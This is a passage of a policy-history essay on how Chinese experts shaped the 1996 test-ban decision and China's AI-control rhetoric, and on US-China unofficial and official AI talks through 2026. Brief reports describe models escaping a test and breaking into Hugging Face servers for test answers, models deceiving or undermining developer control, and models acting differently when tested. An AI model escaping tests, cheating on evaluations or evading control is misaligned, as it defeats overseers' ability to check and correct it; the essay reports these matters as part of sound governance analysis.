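Most Chinese experts never had the freedom to campaign, unlike British experts, who gave it up when they joined the government. Nearly all work for state universities, academies or laboratories, and they cannot openly oppose a decision once the party leadership has made it. Outsiders see very little of how the leadership decides. *The Minimum Means of Reprisal*, a dissertation on Chinese nuclear policy, calls the leadership's inner deliberations "only barely perceptible". One of the better-documented cases is China's 1996 decision to stop testing nuclear weapons, a step its own weapons scientists wanted to delay.

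### Weapons scientists and the test ban

The Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan attended the first Pugwash conference in 1957. In the special issue that Kraft and colleagues introduced, the historian Gordon Barrett treats this participation as "people's diplomacy", unofficial contact that served the state's foreign policy. The participation ended when that policy changed, as Beijing quarrelled with Moscow and built its own bomb. After 1960, Chinese scientists stayed away from Pugwash for about 25 years.

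They returned in 1985, and from 1988 a Chinese group that included several people from the nuclear weapons programme met regularly with a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. Other people also carried ideas home. *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (Medeiros 2001) dates official American-Chinese discussions of arms control to the early 1980s.

The scientists came back with knowledge of arms control as a technical field, which had hardly existed in China before. By the mid-1990s one of the weapons programme's institutes had an arms control research division. Sun Xiangli, a physicist there, wrote a study of the test ban that Stanford University published in 1997. Du Xiangwan, a senior weapons scientist, edited a Chinese book on the science and technology of nuclear arms control. China now had specialists who could discuss verification in the same terms as the Americans.

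The Chinese weapons scientists shared the Americans' concepts but reached different conclusions. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, report that the army and the weapons laboratories did not oppose the treaty but argued that China was "not technically ready" to sign. One of their reasons was that the United States was confident in its warheads without further tests. American physicists had used the same point to persuade Clinton that a complete ban was safe. Chinese designers, who had conducted far fewer tests, concluded from it that a ban would preserve the American lead. They also worried that the United States might build missile defences, which could stop the few Chinese missiles likely to survive a first strike.

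The Foreign Ministry argued for signing. It said China's image as a responsible great power was at stake, and a test ban would encourage the United States and Russia to disarm further. Sha Zukang, the ambassador at the talks, put this case to the military leadership. Foreign pressure helped him. China was the only country still testing after France finished its last tests in January 1996. Japan had frozen grants to China, and Central Asian governments were complaining about the tests' effects on their environment. The leadership sided with the ministry, and China signed in September.

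The weapons scientists may never have had a chance to keep China out of the nuclear test ban treaty. Chinese leaders said from the start of the negotiations that they wanted a treaty by the end of 1996, which suggests to Gill and Medeiros that they had decided to join in principle by 1993 or earlier. The scientists had more success with the timing. China carried out six tests in the 25 months to July 1996, about double its average rate of 45 tests in about 32 years. Meanwhile, its negotiators held out for an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, and they dropped their main objections only after Beijing had announced that it would stop after one more test.

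Not all of China's arms control specialists wanted delay. Zou Yunhua, a serving army officer, wrote in January 1994 that a test ban was "an inevitable development" and later joined the delegation in Geneva. Such specialists probably made the negotiations easier, but China would very likely have signed even without their foreign contacts, because the ministry argued for signing on diplomatic grounds. The Chinese weapons programme may also have been further advanced than Western analysts thought, which would have made a ban easier to accept.

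Much of the evidence comes from the participants. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) draws partly on Chinese arms control experts and on the American analysts who regularly meet them. Both groups know the subject well but have little reason to conclude that their meetings were unimportant.

### Did China learn or adapt?

In a 1996 article, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked whether changes in Chinese arms control policy came from learning or adaptation. A government learns when new information changes its beliefs about what makes it safe, and adapts when it keeps those beliefs but changes its behaviour because the old behaviour has become too damaging. Johnston found more adaptation than learning. Gill and Medeiros's account of the test ban supports this, since the arguments that won were about Chinese national interests rather than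 cooperative security.

Johnston's later book *Social States* adds a third possibility, social influence, in which a government gives something up to protect its standing even though nobody threatens to punish it. The test ban is one of his examples. Experts can still matter under this explanation, because they help create the opinion that a government cares about. But it attributes more influence to the international campaign against testing than to private conversations between physicists.

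Learning and adaptation would lead to different behaviour once the pressure eases. After the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China could have resumed testing with less diplomatic damage. It has not ratified the treaty, but the only sign that it has tested since July 1996 is the ambiguous seismic evidence behind American accusations. This apparent restraint fits learning reasonably well, but it also fits adaptation, because a Chinese test would have given the other nuclear powers an excuse to resume their own.

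Experts can also learn about arms control without accepting American theory. *Keeping Pace with the Times*, an article in *International Security*, describes a Chinese arms control tradition with its own history of nuclear learning. A Chinese physicist could understand the concept of strategic stability and still think it mostly served the two countries with the largest arsenals.

Johnston (2021), in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*, challenges the popular view in Washington that decades of engagement failed to change China's preferences. He points out that this view depends partly on a mostly unstated claim about what would have happened without engagement. Claims that scientific exchanges succeeded have the same weakness.

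### How AI expertise reaches the leadership

The most direct channel is the Politburo study session. The party's roughly two dozen top leaders regularly gather to hear an expert lecture on a subject, and Xi Jinping, the party leader, then gives a speech. Two sessions have dealt with AI, one in October 2018 with Gao Wen of Peking University and one in April 2025 with Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University. Party officials choose the subject and the lecturer, so an invitation shows that the leadership already wants to hear about that subject.

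Ministries have standing committees of experts. In 2019 the science ministry set up a committee on AI governance under Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University. That year it published principles under which AI should be safe and controllable. A national committee on cybersecurity standards, which includes companies and research institutes, issues a more technical document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. Experts probably have the most influence over texts like these, since officials need them to write the details.

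State-backed laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory both build models and study their risks, so the government can consult its own technical staff. University reports also draw on people from state bodies. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026), a Fudan University report on superintelligence by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues, includes contributors from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China Electronics Standardization Institute. Company founders also have access to the leadership. In January 2025 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, spoke at a meeting held by Premier Li Qiang.

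A few senior scientists have enough prestige to speak up without a committee. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004 and later gave up his American citizenship. Xi wrote him a personal letter in June 2024. The published letter praised his teaching and research and was not about AI risk, so it is evidence that Xi respects him more than that Xi takes his advice. A year later Yao warned publicly of "existential risks" from AI and said that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people.

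Yao, Xue and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, are independent in a narrow sense. They hold no power over AI policy, their scientific reputations do not depend on any one minister, and they can take positions that the government has not taken. Zeng signed both the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause and the statement on extinction risk, and some senior Chinese scientists have signed joint statements with Western scientists. But the state employs them, and they have no free press or opposition party to turn to if it ignores them. They resemble Evgeny Velikhov more than Hans Bethe, and Evangelista's paradox of state strength applies to them.

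In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, printed an interview with Zeng about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. He said that current methods of training models on human feedback would probably fail for superintelligence, and that it would be better to slow down a little than to rush. He also endorsed Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative and aimed his criticism of reckless development mainly at advanced countries. An English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), carried a note that the views were not necessarily those of the newspaper. A scientist could therefore use the party press to recommend slowing down, as long as he did not say that Chinese policy was wrong.

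### From controllable AI to the *Qiushi* essay

Chinese policy used the language of control before 2023. The 2017 national AI plan said that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable". The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so a demand for *anquan* may be about accidents, foreign attacks or political stability.

The language became more specific in 2023. That July, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments", and Zeng, who briefed the same meeting, warned of human extinction. In October 2023 the foreign ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative, and in July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects the Security Council statements and others like them. MIRI is an American nonprofit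 that wants an international halt to superintelligence, so it had reason to pick the most encouraging ones.

China also created a counterpart to the British and American institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. MIRI dates the association's founding to June 2025, though its members had presented it at a summit in Paris that February. Yao, Xue and Zeng are among its leaders. It connects existing institutions and mainly represents China abroad, whereas the British institute has a large staff of its own to test models. The association gives the experts a recognised body but no power to inspect Chinese companies' models.

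At the April 2025 study session, Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under control. He used nearly the same list on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, adding that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Ten days later *Nanfang Daily*, the party newspaper of Guangdong province, repeated his older formula of safe, reliable and controllable AI. It also quoted him comparing AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

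Not all articles in Party publications were alarmed about AI. In June 2026 Yang Jianlei, writing in *Hongqi Wengao*, called the fear that machines would replace people a confusion that could lead to strategic mistakes. He described AI as a tool of production with no consciousness or values of its own. *Hongqi Wengao* is a sister journal of *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's journal of theory, and *Qiushi*'s website carried the article.

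Six weeks later the same website published a very different commentary by Zhong Yan on who should be blamed if AI gets out of control. It described how two OpenAI models had escaped from a test that July and broken into the servers of the software platform Hugging Face, apparently looking for the test answers. It also explained Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips. The commentary blamed the market-led American approach for the incident and criticised Europe for regulating so strictly that it held back innovation.

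In September a third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework warned that AI might show a self-accelerating trend, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers were warning about. On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. China had already postponed a general AI law, which was in the government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in the 2025 plan.

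The strongest warning came on 16 November in *Qiushi*. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an author writing as Qing Yuan said that frontier models already showed signs of breaking free of human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differed from what people expected, and could even threaten human survival.

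Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs (2026) reports his view in *Trump on superintelligence*, but cautions that readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion instead of a change of policy, and that it does not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also understood the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

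The rest of the essay supports a cautious reading. The warning takes up one sentence, after passages on faked recordings, attacks on water and power systems, and military AI. The essay calls for governments to set safety limits but leave companies room to experiment. It suggests that countries first cooperate on uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, which would do little about an AI that had escaped control. It criticizes export controls and exclusive clubs of countries, and praises the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in 2026.

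### Scientists, party control or diplomacy?

Scientists' campaigns cannot explain everything the party says about controlling AI. The 2017 formula came years before the AI safety community had much of a hearing in Beijing, so the community's later campaigns fail the hoop test for that part of the language. They pass it for the newer part, because Zeng and Yao had both spoken of threats to human survival well before such threats appeared in *Qiushi*, and they led the body that represents China on the subject.

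Passing that test does not show that the journal got the idea from them. The *Qiushi* essay quotes Xi and names no scientist. Zhong's July commentary cites only foreign experts: Geoffrey Hinton on the chance of losing control, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun as a sceptic. A Chinese editor could have learned about the risk from the news. Self-improving AI was not a new idea in China either. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a Chinese paper from about 2015 that discussed it, though its author was hopeful about the result.

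The party also has its own reasons to want control over AI. It governs through its command of officials, information and the army, and an AI that nobody commands would threaten all three. Chinese leaders already assume that control is worth its drawbacks, while companies and officials in the United States have to be persuaded. This wish for control, which Kalish's thesis also emphasises, explains why safety language met so little resistance. It explains less well why a party journal would write about an AI with its own goals, since a government worried only about political content or leaked technology would not need that idea.

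Diplomacy fits the timing better, since *Qiushi* published the essay three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. Warning of a danger that no country can handle alone supports China's case for international bodies in which it has a leading role. An essay on the website of CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua, argues that everyone involved uses such language to position themselves. The essay says American companies present themselves as essential partners in controlling the danger, while China calls AI safety a global public good to challenge Western dominance. Thorbecke notes that Beijing has also rejected some foreign warnings as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back. Beijing therefore seems to acknowledge the risk more readily when the remedy does not slow Chinese companies.

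But *Qiushi* is written in Chinese, mainly for party officials, and a message for Washington could have appeared somewhere more visible. On 27 November, after the meeting with Trump, the journal's website published a shortened version of the essay. It left out the complaints about export controls and the praise for the new organisation but kept the warning about human survival. This is weak evidence that the editors saw no need to drop the warning after the summit, because they had simply reused the essay's first part.

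The most likely explanation combines all three. Chinese and foreign scientists supplied the idea of AI with goals of its own, the party's concern for control made the idea acceptable, and a diplomatic campaign gave *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, an occasion to print it. Without the scientists, China would probably still have demanded controllable AI and a larger say in global rules, but *Qiushi* would probably not have discussed human extinction. On this account, the scientists influenced the agenda, but there is little evidence so far that this has changed what Chinese laboratories are allowed to do.

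Internal documents would settle the question best, for example a memorandum from Yao or Zeng that an official copied into a draft, or notes from a meeting at which a leader changed position. Historians may wait decades for those, but the promised legislation could provide evidence much sooner. If leaders are convinced that AI might escape control, they would probably require Chinese developers to test for it, even where this delays a product. If they mostly want political control, the law would probably concentrate on content, data and access to models. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* suggests watching whether Xi's speech leads to more technical safety research or to tighter regulatory control of the industry. Possible limits on access to Chinese open models would be weak evidence on their own because, as the same contributor notes, they could come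 from either safety concerns or fear of losing know-how.

Suppose that convinced leaders would have a 60% chance of requiring loss-of-control tests by law, and leaders who were only positioning themselves a 15% chance. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should be 80% confident that the leaders were convinced if the law required the tests, and about 32% confident if it did not. A strict law would therefore be good evidence that the leaders were convinced, but a weak one would leave more doubt, because convinced leaders might also hold back for fear of falling behind the United States.

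Enforcement would be a harder test than the wording of a law. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to the process that *Qiushi* warned about. Before Zhipu goes ahead, regulators could ask it to show that it can stop such a model. That would delay a leading Chinese company and bring China little diplomatic credit, so it would be much better evidence that the leadership believes the warning than another speech would be.

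## Unofficial US-China talks on AI, 2019 to 2026

Andrew Yao and other senior Chinese scientists have also warned about AI in joint statements with Western colleagues. American and Chinese security specialists have held a separate series of private talks since 2019. Some participants say such talks made it possible for Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to state in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Critics reply that neither leader would ever have given that decision to a machine.

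### Who meets, and how often

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, holds the security talks with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University. According to *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024), the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for them, and the two teams met regularly in neutral countries through a pandemic and a change of American president. The participants hope to give officials new ideas, and little of what they say becomes public. Ryan Hass, who directs the think tank's China centre, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that over seven years, some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and then one would achieve a good deal.

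The nonprofit Safe AI Forum organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists who write for the public. The scientists include Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. They first met in England in 2023. In Beijing in 2024 they agreed on "red lines" that would forbid AI that can copy or improve itself without human help, seek power, deceive its creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

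Later that year, in Venice, they proposed a way to enforce the red lines. Developers would have to show their own governments that a model would not cross one. A model with modest abilities would need only limited testing. Above an early-warning threshold, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that the chance of harm was low. A government could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued. An international body would agree on minimum measures such as registering models. The scientists also wanted safety and verification research funds that would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development. In July 2025 they met again in Shanghai and warned that some models already showed a tendency to undermine their developers' control.

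In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels calls the Venice agreement the first of its kind between leading scientists from East and West, although the Venice text cites the earlier consensus in Beijing. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting and helps pay for the Brookings talks, so he has a reason to rate the agreement highly. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has adopted the system the scientists described.

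Several other American organisations run talks that cover AI. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) mentions the Center for Strategic and International Studies, whose talks are mainly about economics, and the National Committee on US-China Relations. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, attended several discussions of AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 and called them "very substantive".

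Pugwash also worked on AI that summer, gathering 20 specialists from computer science, physics, law, geopolitics and industry in Rome on 13 July. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) lists measures they considered, including better ways to authenticate orders, limits on silent software updates, and agreements not to attack nuclear command systems. The summary presents these as a range of views, not a consensus. From 14 to 16 July, Pugwash helped run the Nobel laureates' assembly on AI and nuclear war at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome, which ended with a public declaration. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* lists creating public awareness as one of the assembly's two purposes. During the Cold War, Pugwash had largely forgone public pressure in order to keep governments' trust, but in 2026 it pursued both within four days.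 Neither event was set up as a channel between the US and Chinese governments.

### Five official meetings

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the talks produced no decisions or joint statement. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese side rebuked Washington over its restrictions. The Carnegie Endowment blames a mismatch between the delegations, since the US sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks and China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Hass said the meeting was "shambolic" and lacked diplomatic preparation.

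Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Brookings talks with helping to lay the groundwork for Geneva. If they did, that groundwork had an important gap, because after five years of contact the participants either did not know that the two governments wanted different meetings, or knew and could not get anyone to act on it.

Six months later, Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue on AI but found the team uninterested. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes him saying in May 2026 that this had "all changed in the past few weeks". The cause was Anthropic's Mythos model, whose skill at finding flaws in software alarmed both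 governments.

At their Beijing summit that month, Trump and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI. China gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy. China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first meeting took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States.

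Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "SI", for Trump's "Super Intelligence", where the Chinese text had "AI". Officials had clearly negotiated the wording together, which they had not managed to do in Geneva.

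The next round was due in November, when Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen. On 10 November Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

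### The promise on nuclear weapons

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in Track II talks on military AI, told NPR that Biden and Xi's 2024 nuclear statement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue". AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the two leaders found it easy to agree because they "would never have considered" letting AI decide on a launch.

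If Shanahan is right, the record should show that experts discussed the subject unofficially before the presidents did, and that China was reluctant until those discussions persuaded it. If the promise required no sacrifice, the record should show that both governments were already following it and that neither had to change any plans.

There is good evidence that the two governments gave up very little by making this promise. The Pentagon had made nearly the same one for the United States in 2022. In China, as AI Frontiers points out, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch, and Xi holds that post. He has concentrated so much power in his own hands that he is unlikely to give this decision to a computer. The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 requests by the Chinese armed forces for AI-related work, none of which involved using AI for nuclear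 decisions.

However, a promise that required no concessions should have been quick to get. China did not join the American position until two years after the Pentagon adopted it, and the Geneva meeting ended without an agreement. Some of this delay has ordinary explanations, since presidents seldom meet and the Chinese delegation in Geneva cared more about chips. But a government may also hesitate over a harmless promise because it suspects a trap. Chinese officials could have worried, for instance, that Washington would next ask how their nuclear command system worked. Unofficial talks are well suited to finding out whether a proposal has a hidden purpose, because an expert can ask without committing anyone.

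The Brookings talks on AI in national security began five years before the statement, so the dates are compatible with Shanahan's account. But American officials did not need Track II to think of the idea, because in 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that Washington make this promise and seek the same from Russia and China.

People also moved between government and the think tanks. Colin Kahl was the Pentagon's policy chief when it made its own promise in 2022. In January 2025, two months after the Biden-Xi statement, he opened a public discussion of AI with American and Chinese speakers, including Dong Ting of CISS. The founder of the Minderoo Foundation also spoke (Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025)). Because the same people have worked in both government and think tanks, it is hard to say whether an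 idea that appears in Track II began there.

Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council in 2022, described to NPR how ideas moved from unofficial meetings into official negotiations. After China cut off military talks that year, American officials used Track II meetings to try out ideas about how the talks could resume, at what level and on which subjects. They then took those ideas into official negotiations, and Biden and Xi agreed to restart military talks in 2023. Beran's account is better evidence than Shanahan's because she was inside the government and describes each step. But the government was using the experts to test its own proposals, so the Track II meetings may have made an agreement easier without the experts supplying any of its content.

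Something similar probably happened with the nuclear statement. The talks may well have brought the agreement forward by reassuring Chinese specialists about American motives. But saying the talks made it "only possible" is too strong, because the United States already had the policy and Xi had good reason to want it. Without Track II, American officials would still have proposed the statement, and China would probably have accepted it at that summit or a later one. An account from a Chinese official who had opposed the statement and then changed his mind would justify giving the talks more credit, but the public claims come from Americans.

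The 2024 promise also leaves out much of what worries specialists. The participants in Pugwash's Rome workshop warned that a human who formally approves a launch may have little real control if AI has chosen the information, framed the options and left no time to think. According to AI Frontiers, hypersonic weapons use AI to manoeuvre around sensors and so come much closer before anyone detects them, which can cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

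### Proposals and agreements in 2026

The 2026 agreements resemble several things outside experts had asked for. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, July 2026) proposed a modest exchange of technical practices, with export controls not up for negotiation. An essay from CISS, the Chinese host of the Brookings talks, recommended starting with misuse by non-state actors.

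| Subject | Outside experts | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | International Dialogues, Venice, 2024: "incident reporting and contingency plans" | September 2026: "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents |
| Non-state actors | CISS, after the May 2026 summit: begin with preventing misuse by them | Bessent, May 2026: keep powerful models away from them |
| Testing | MacCarthy and Schonander, July 2026: exchange technical best practices | Bessent, November 2026: exchange best practices for testing before release |

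The experts' strongest claim to influence concerns communication about AI incidents. The Venice statement came two years before the agreement, and a Chinese scholar whose proposals aisafetychina summarised had also suggested ways to communicate about AI incidents before the Washington summit. But the Venice scientists wanted safety authorities in many countries to report incidents as part of an international system, whereas Trump and Xi agreed to a line between two governments. That is closer to the Cold War nuclear hotline, which officials know well. Officials were also discussing an emergency channel before the Beijing summit in May 2026, so they cannot have got the idea from a proposal published after that summit.

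The CISS essay came too late to have suggested non-state actors as a subject. It refers to a "renewed dialogue", so its author was responding to an official decision. But experts had already raised the issue in private. R. David Edelman, a former US official at MIT who takes part in the Brookings talks, said that Chinese participants were among those who had expressed concern about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He said this after the May summit but was describing conversations over several years.

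MacCarthy and Schonander wrote four months before Bessent's speech and used nearly the same words. The similarity is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because diplomats usually offer to exchange "best practices" when they do not want to negotiate limits. Officials can also borrow an expert's phrase without the idea. After the Beijing summit, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called for a relationship of "strategic stability" on the basis of "fairness and reciprocity", but arms controllers used "strategic stability" to mean something that has little to do with fairness in trade.

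Outside experts also tried to shape the details. Shortly before one of the official meetings, Godek and Elmgren called for a standing dialogue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They modelled it partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. In their view, such arrangements last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. A telephone line can operate without regular meetings, but officials who have never met may not know how to interpret a warning they receive over it.

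At a Brookings discussion in October 2026, described in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted technical exchanges on how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, and on how to build a test environment that a model cannot escape. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that each side begin by sharing limited information about incidents, including some that were already public. The governments' one-sentence agreement on the channel lacked this kind of detail. If officials later adopt such a procedure, experts will have a much stronger claim to have influenced it than to have influenced the decision to talk.

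Mythos best explains that decision. American and Chinese experts had been meeting since 2019, and during the transition Sullivan had recommended in person that the official dialogue continue, but the Trump administration became interested only after it saw what the model could do. Without the unofficial talks, the two governments would probably still have agreed on some kind of channel in 2026, though they might have taken longer to find subjects both were willing to discuss.

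### Access at home

Hass has heard officials doubt that people outside government can advance these discussions at all. Edelman gave three answers in the Brookings interview. First, governments can deny any connection with what experts say, so the experts can explore ideas that would be risky for a diplomat to raise. Second, officials lack time for 100-hour dialogues and 50-page studies. Third, Track II participants don't need better access than official negotiators, as long as they have better ideas.

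The first two answers are convincing, but the third is less so, because someone in the government still has to take up the ideas. Edelman, Hass and Beran are all former officials, so they know how to write for people in power and whom to contact. But an administration that dislikes its predecessors may not listen to them, as Sullivan found. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in the Center for Strategic and International Studies' economic talks, told NPR that Track II needs government support on both sides to work and cannot fill a vacuum in leadership.

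Even a willing president may not have the staff to use the advice. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both governments need agencies that can test models, define thresholds and authorise action, and that without them the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process". Somebody in Washington has to be able to judge how serious an alert from Beijing is, and the American testing centre is an obvious weak point because it has a small budget and a rapid turnover of directors.

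Chinese participants have the opposite difficulty, because many have close ties to the state. CISS belongs to a state university, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, chaired it. An American may learn only what Beijing wants Washington to hear. But Fu Ying also urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at a security conference in February 2026, three months before Trump and Xi agreed to talk. Like the Soviet scientists at Pugwash, people with such ties speak less freely but are more likely to be heard at home. Chan thinks official approval from Beijing "matters a lot" even when the official dialogue is limited, because everyone else on the Chinese side then knows they may engage.

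The two sides also bring different worries. According to NPR, Americans tend to raise cyberattacks and loss of control, while China is concerned with regime stability and making its own chips. When American AI companies called in September 2026 for a global agreement to slow frontier development, the idea was poorly received in China, which was behind. Shanahan has nonetheless noticed a change. Chinese participants now tell him they know they are not at parity but that AI is too important not to discuss.

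Visa requirements and national laws limit these talks. Meeting in a neutral country means neither team needs a visa from the rival government. It also reduces the legal risk, since China broadened its anti-espionage law in 2023 to cover more kinds of data and documents. Under American export rules, telling a foreigner about controlled technology can count as an export, even in conversation. Experts can discuss published tests and general methods fairly safely, but the most useful information about a dangerous model is often unpublished and specific. Chan's proposal to begin with public information would avoid some of this risk, but it would also leave out incidents that companies and governments have kept secret.

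### Do the talks help the rival?

Critics of the talks fear that China will use them to learn American secrets or win relief from export controls. The talks in Geneva give the second fear some support. The Carnegie Endowment, which favours dialogue, says Washington should reject any deal that trades chips for promises about safety. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, does not think AI is ready for arms control, partly because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data they would need.

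Edelman replies that the talks rest on mutual interest and do not require trust. Neither government wants a terrorist to use AI to make a biological weapon, and an American expert who explains how to prevent this gives China nothing it could use against the United States. This argument is weaker for some other subjects. For example, a method for keeping a model inside its test environment would make both countries safer, but by reducing accidents it might also let a Chinese company develop powerful models faster.

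Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, defended the official dialogue in more competitive terms. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her as saying that talking shows Americans where China is going with AI and what its weaknesses are, and asking how they could exploit those weaknesses if they cut themselves off. This is a good answer to Americans who see the talks as a concession to China, but it would be a poor one to give in front of the Chinese delegation, whose critics at home can make the same argument about American weaknesses.

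## Does the nuclear record apply to AI?

Proposals for AI talks between Washington and Beijing borrow from Cold War measures such as the hotline and agreements on safety at sea. These measures may be worth copying even if AI experts have much more or much less influence than nuclear physicists had. The physicists dealt with governments that owned the weapons, while AI experts study models that belong to companies. AI experts also disagree about the danger, often earn their living from the industry, and work on a technology that changes within months.

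### What scholars borrow from nuclear history

In 2025 Hatz reviewed research that uses nuclear history to draw lessons for AI governance. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up their references. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance, engage seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. Forty-three works qualified, and they fall into four groups.

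| Problem | Nuclear precedent | Lesson or proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early years of a powerful technology | Wartime secrecy, the Baruch Plan | Start safety research early, because secrets leak; do not expect rivals to accept a plan that locks in one country's lead |
| Rivalry between states | Mutual assured destruction, "Atoms for Peace" | Deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it; share benefits with countries that accept limits |
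| International institutions | The International Atomic Energy Agency, the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspect and control advanced chips, much as the agency inspects nuclear material |
| Safety at home | Regulation of nuclear power, liability law | Make developers show that risks are below a set limit, report incidents and carry insurance |

Critics object that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, that it changes quickly, and that no event like Hiroshima has made governments agree on the danger. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful. For example, working out why a copy of the atomic energy agency would fail for AI teaches us something about AI. Hatz takes the limits of the historical evidence more seriously. There has been only one nuclear age, the surviving records may be biased, and nobody can find out what would have happened under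 different policies.

The review's selection rules probably make the analogy look more useful than it is. They exclude works that discuss the analogy without making recommendations, and the search did not target the magazines and newspapers where some of the strongest criticism appeared. The review shows that scholars get many ideas from nuclear history, but it cannot show that the ideas would work. Most of the 43 works are about which rules or institutions to copy, and far fewer are about how experts got governments to adopt them.

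### Maas and the organised experts

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, argued in a 2019 article that organised communities of experts can advance arms control for military AI, as they had for nuclear weapons. According to Hatz, Maas is one of several scholars who turn to norms, expert communities and openness between armed forces when formal verification looks too difficult.

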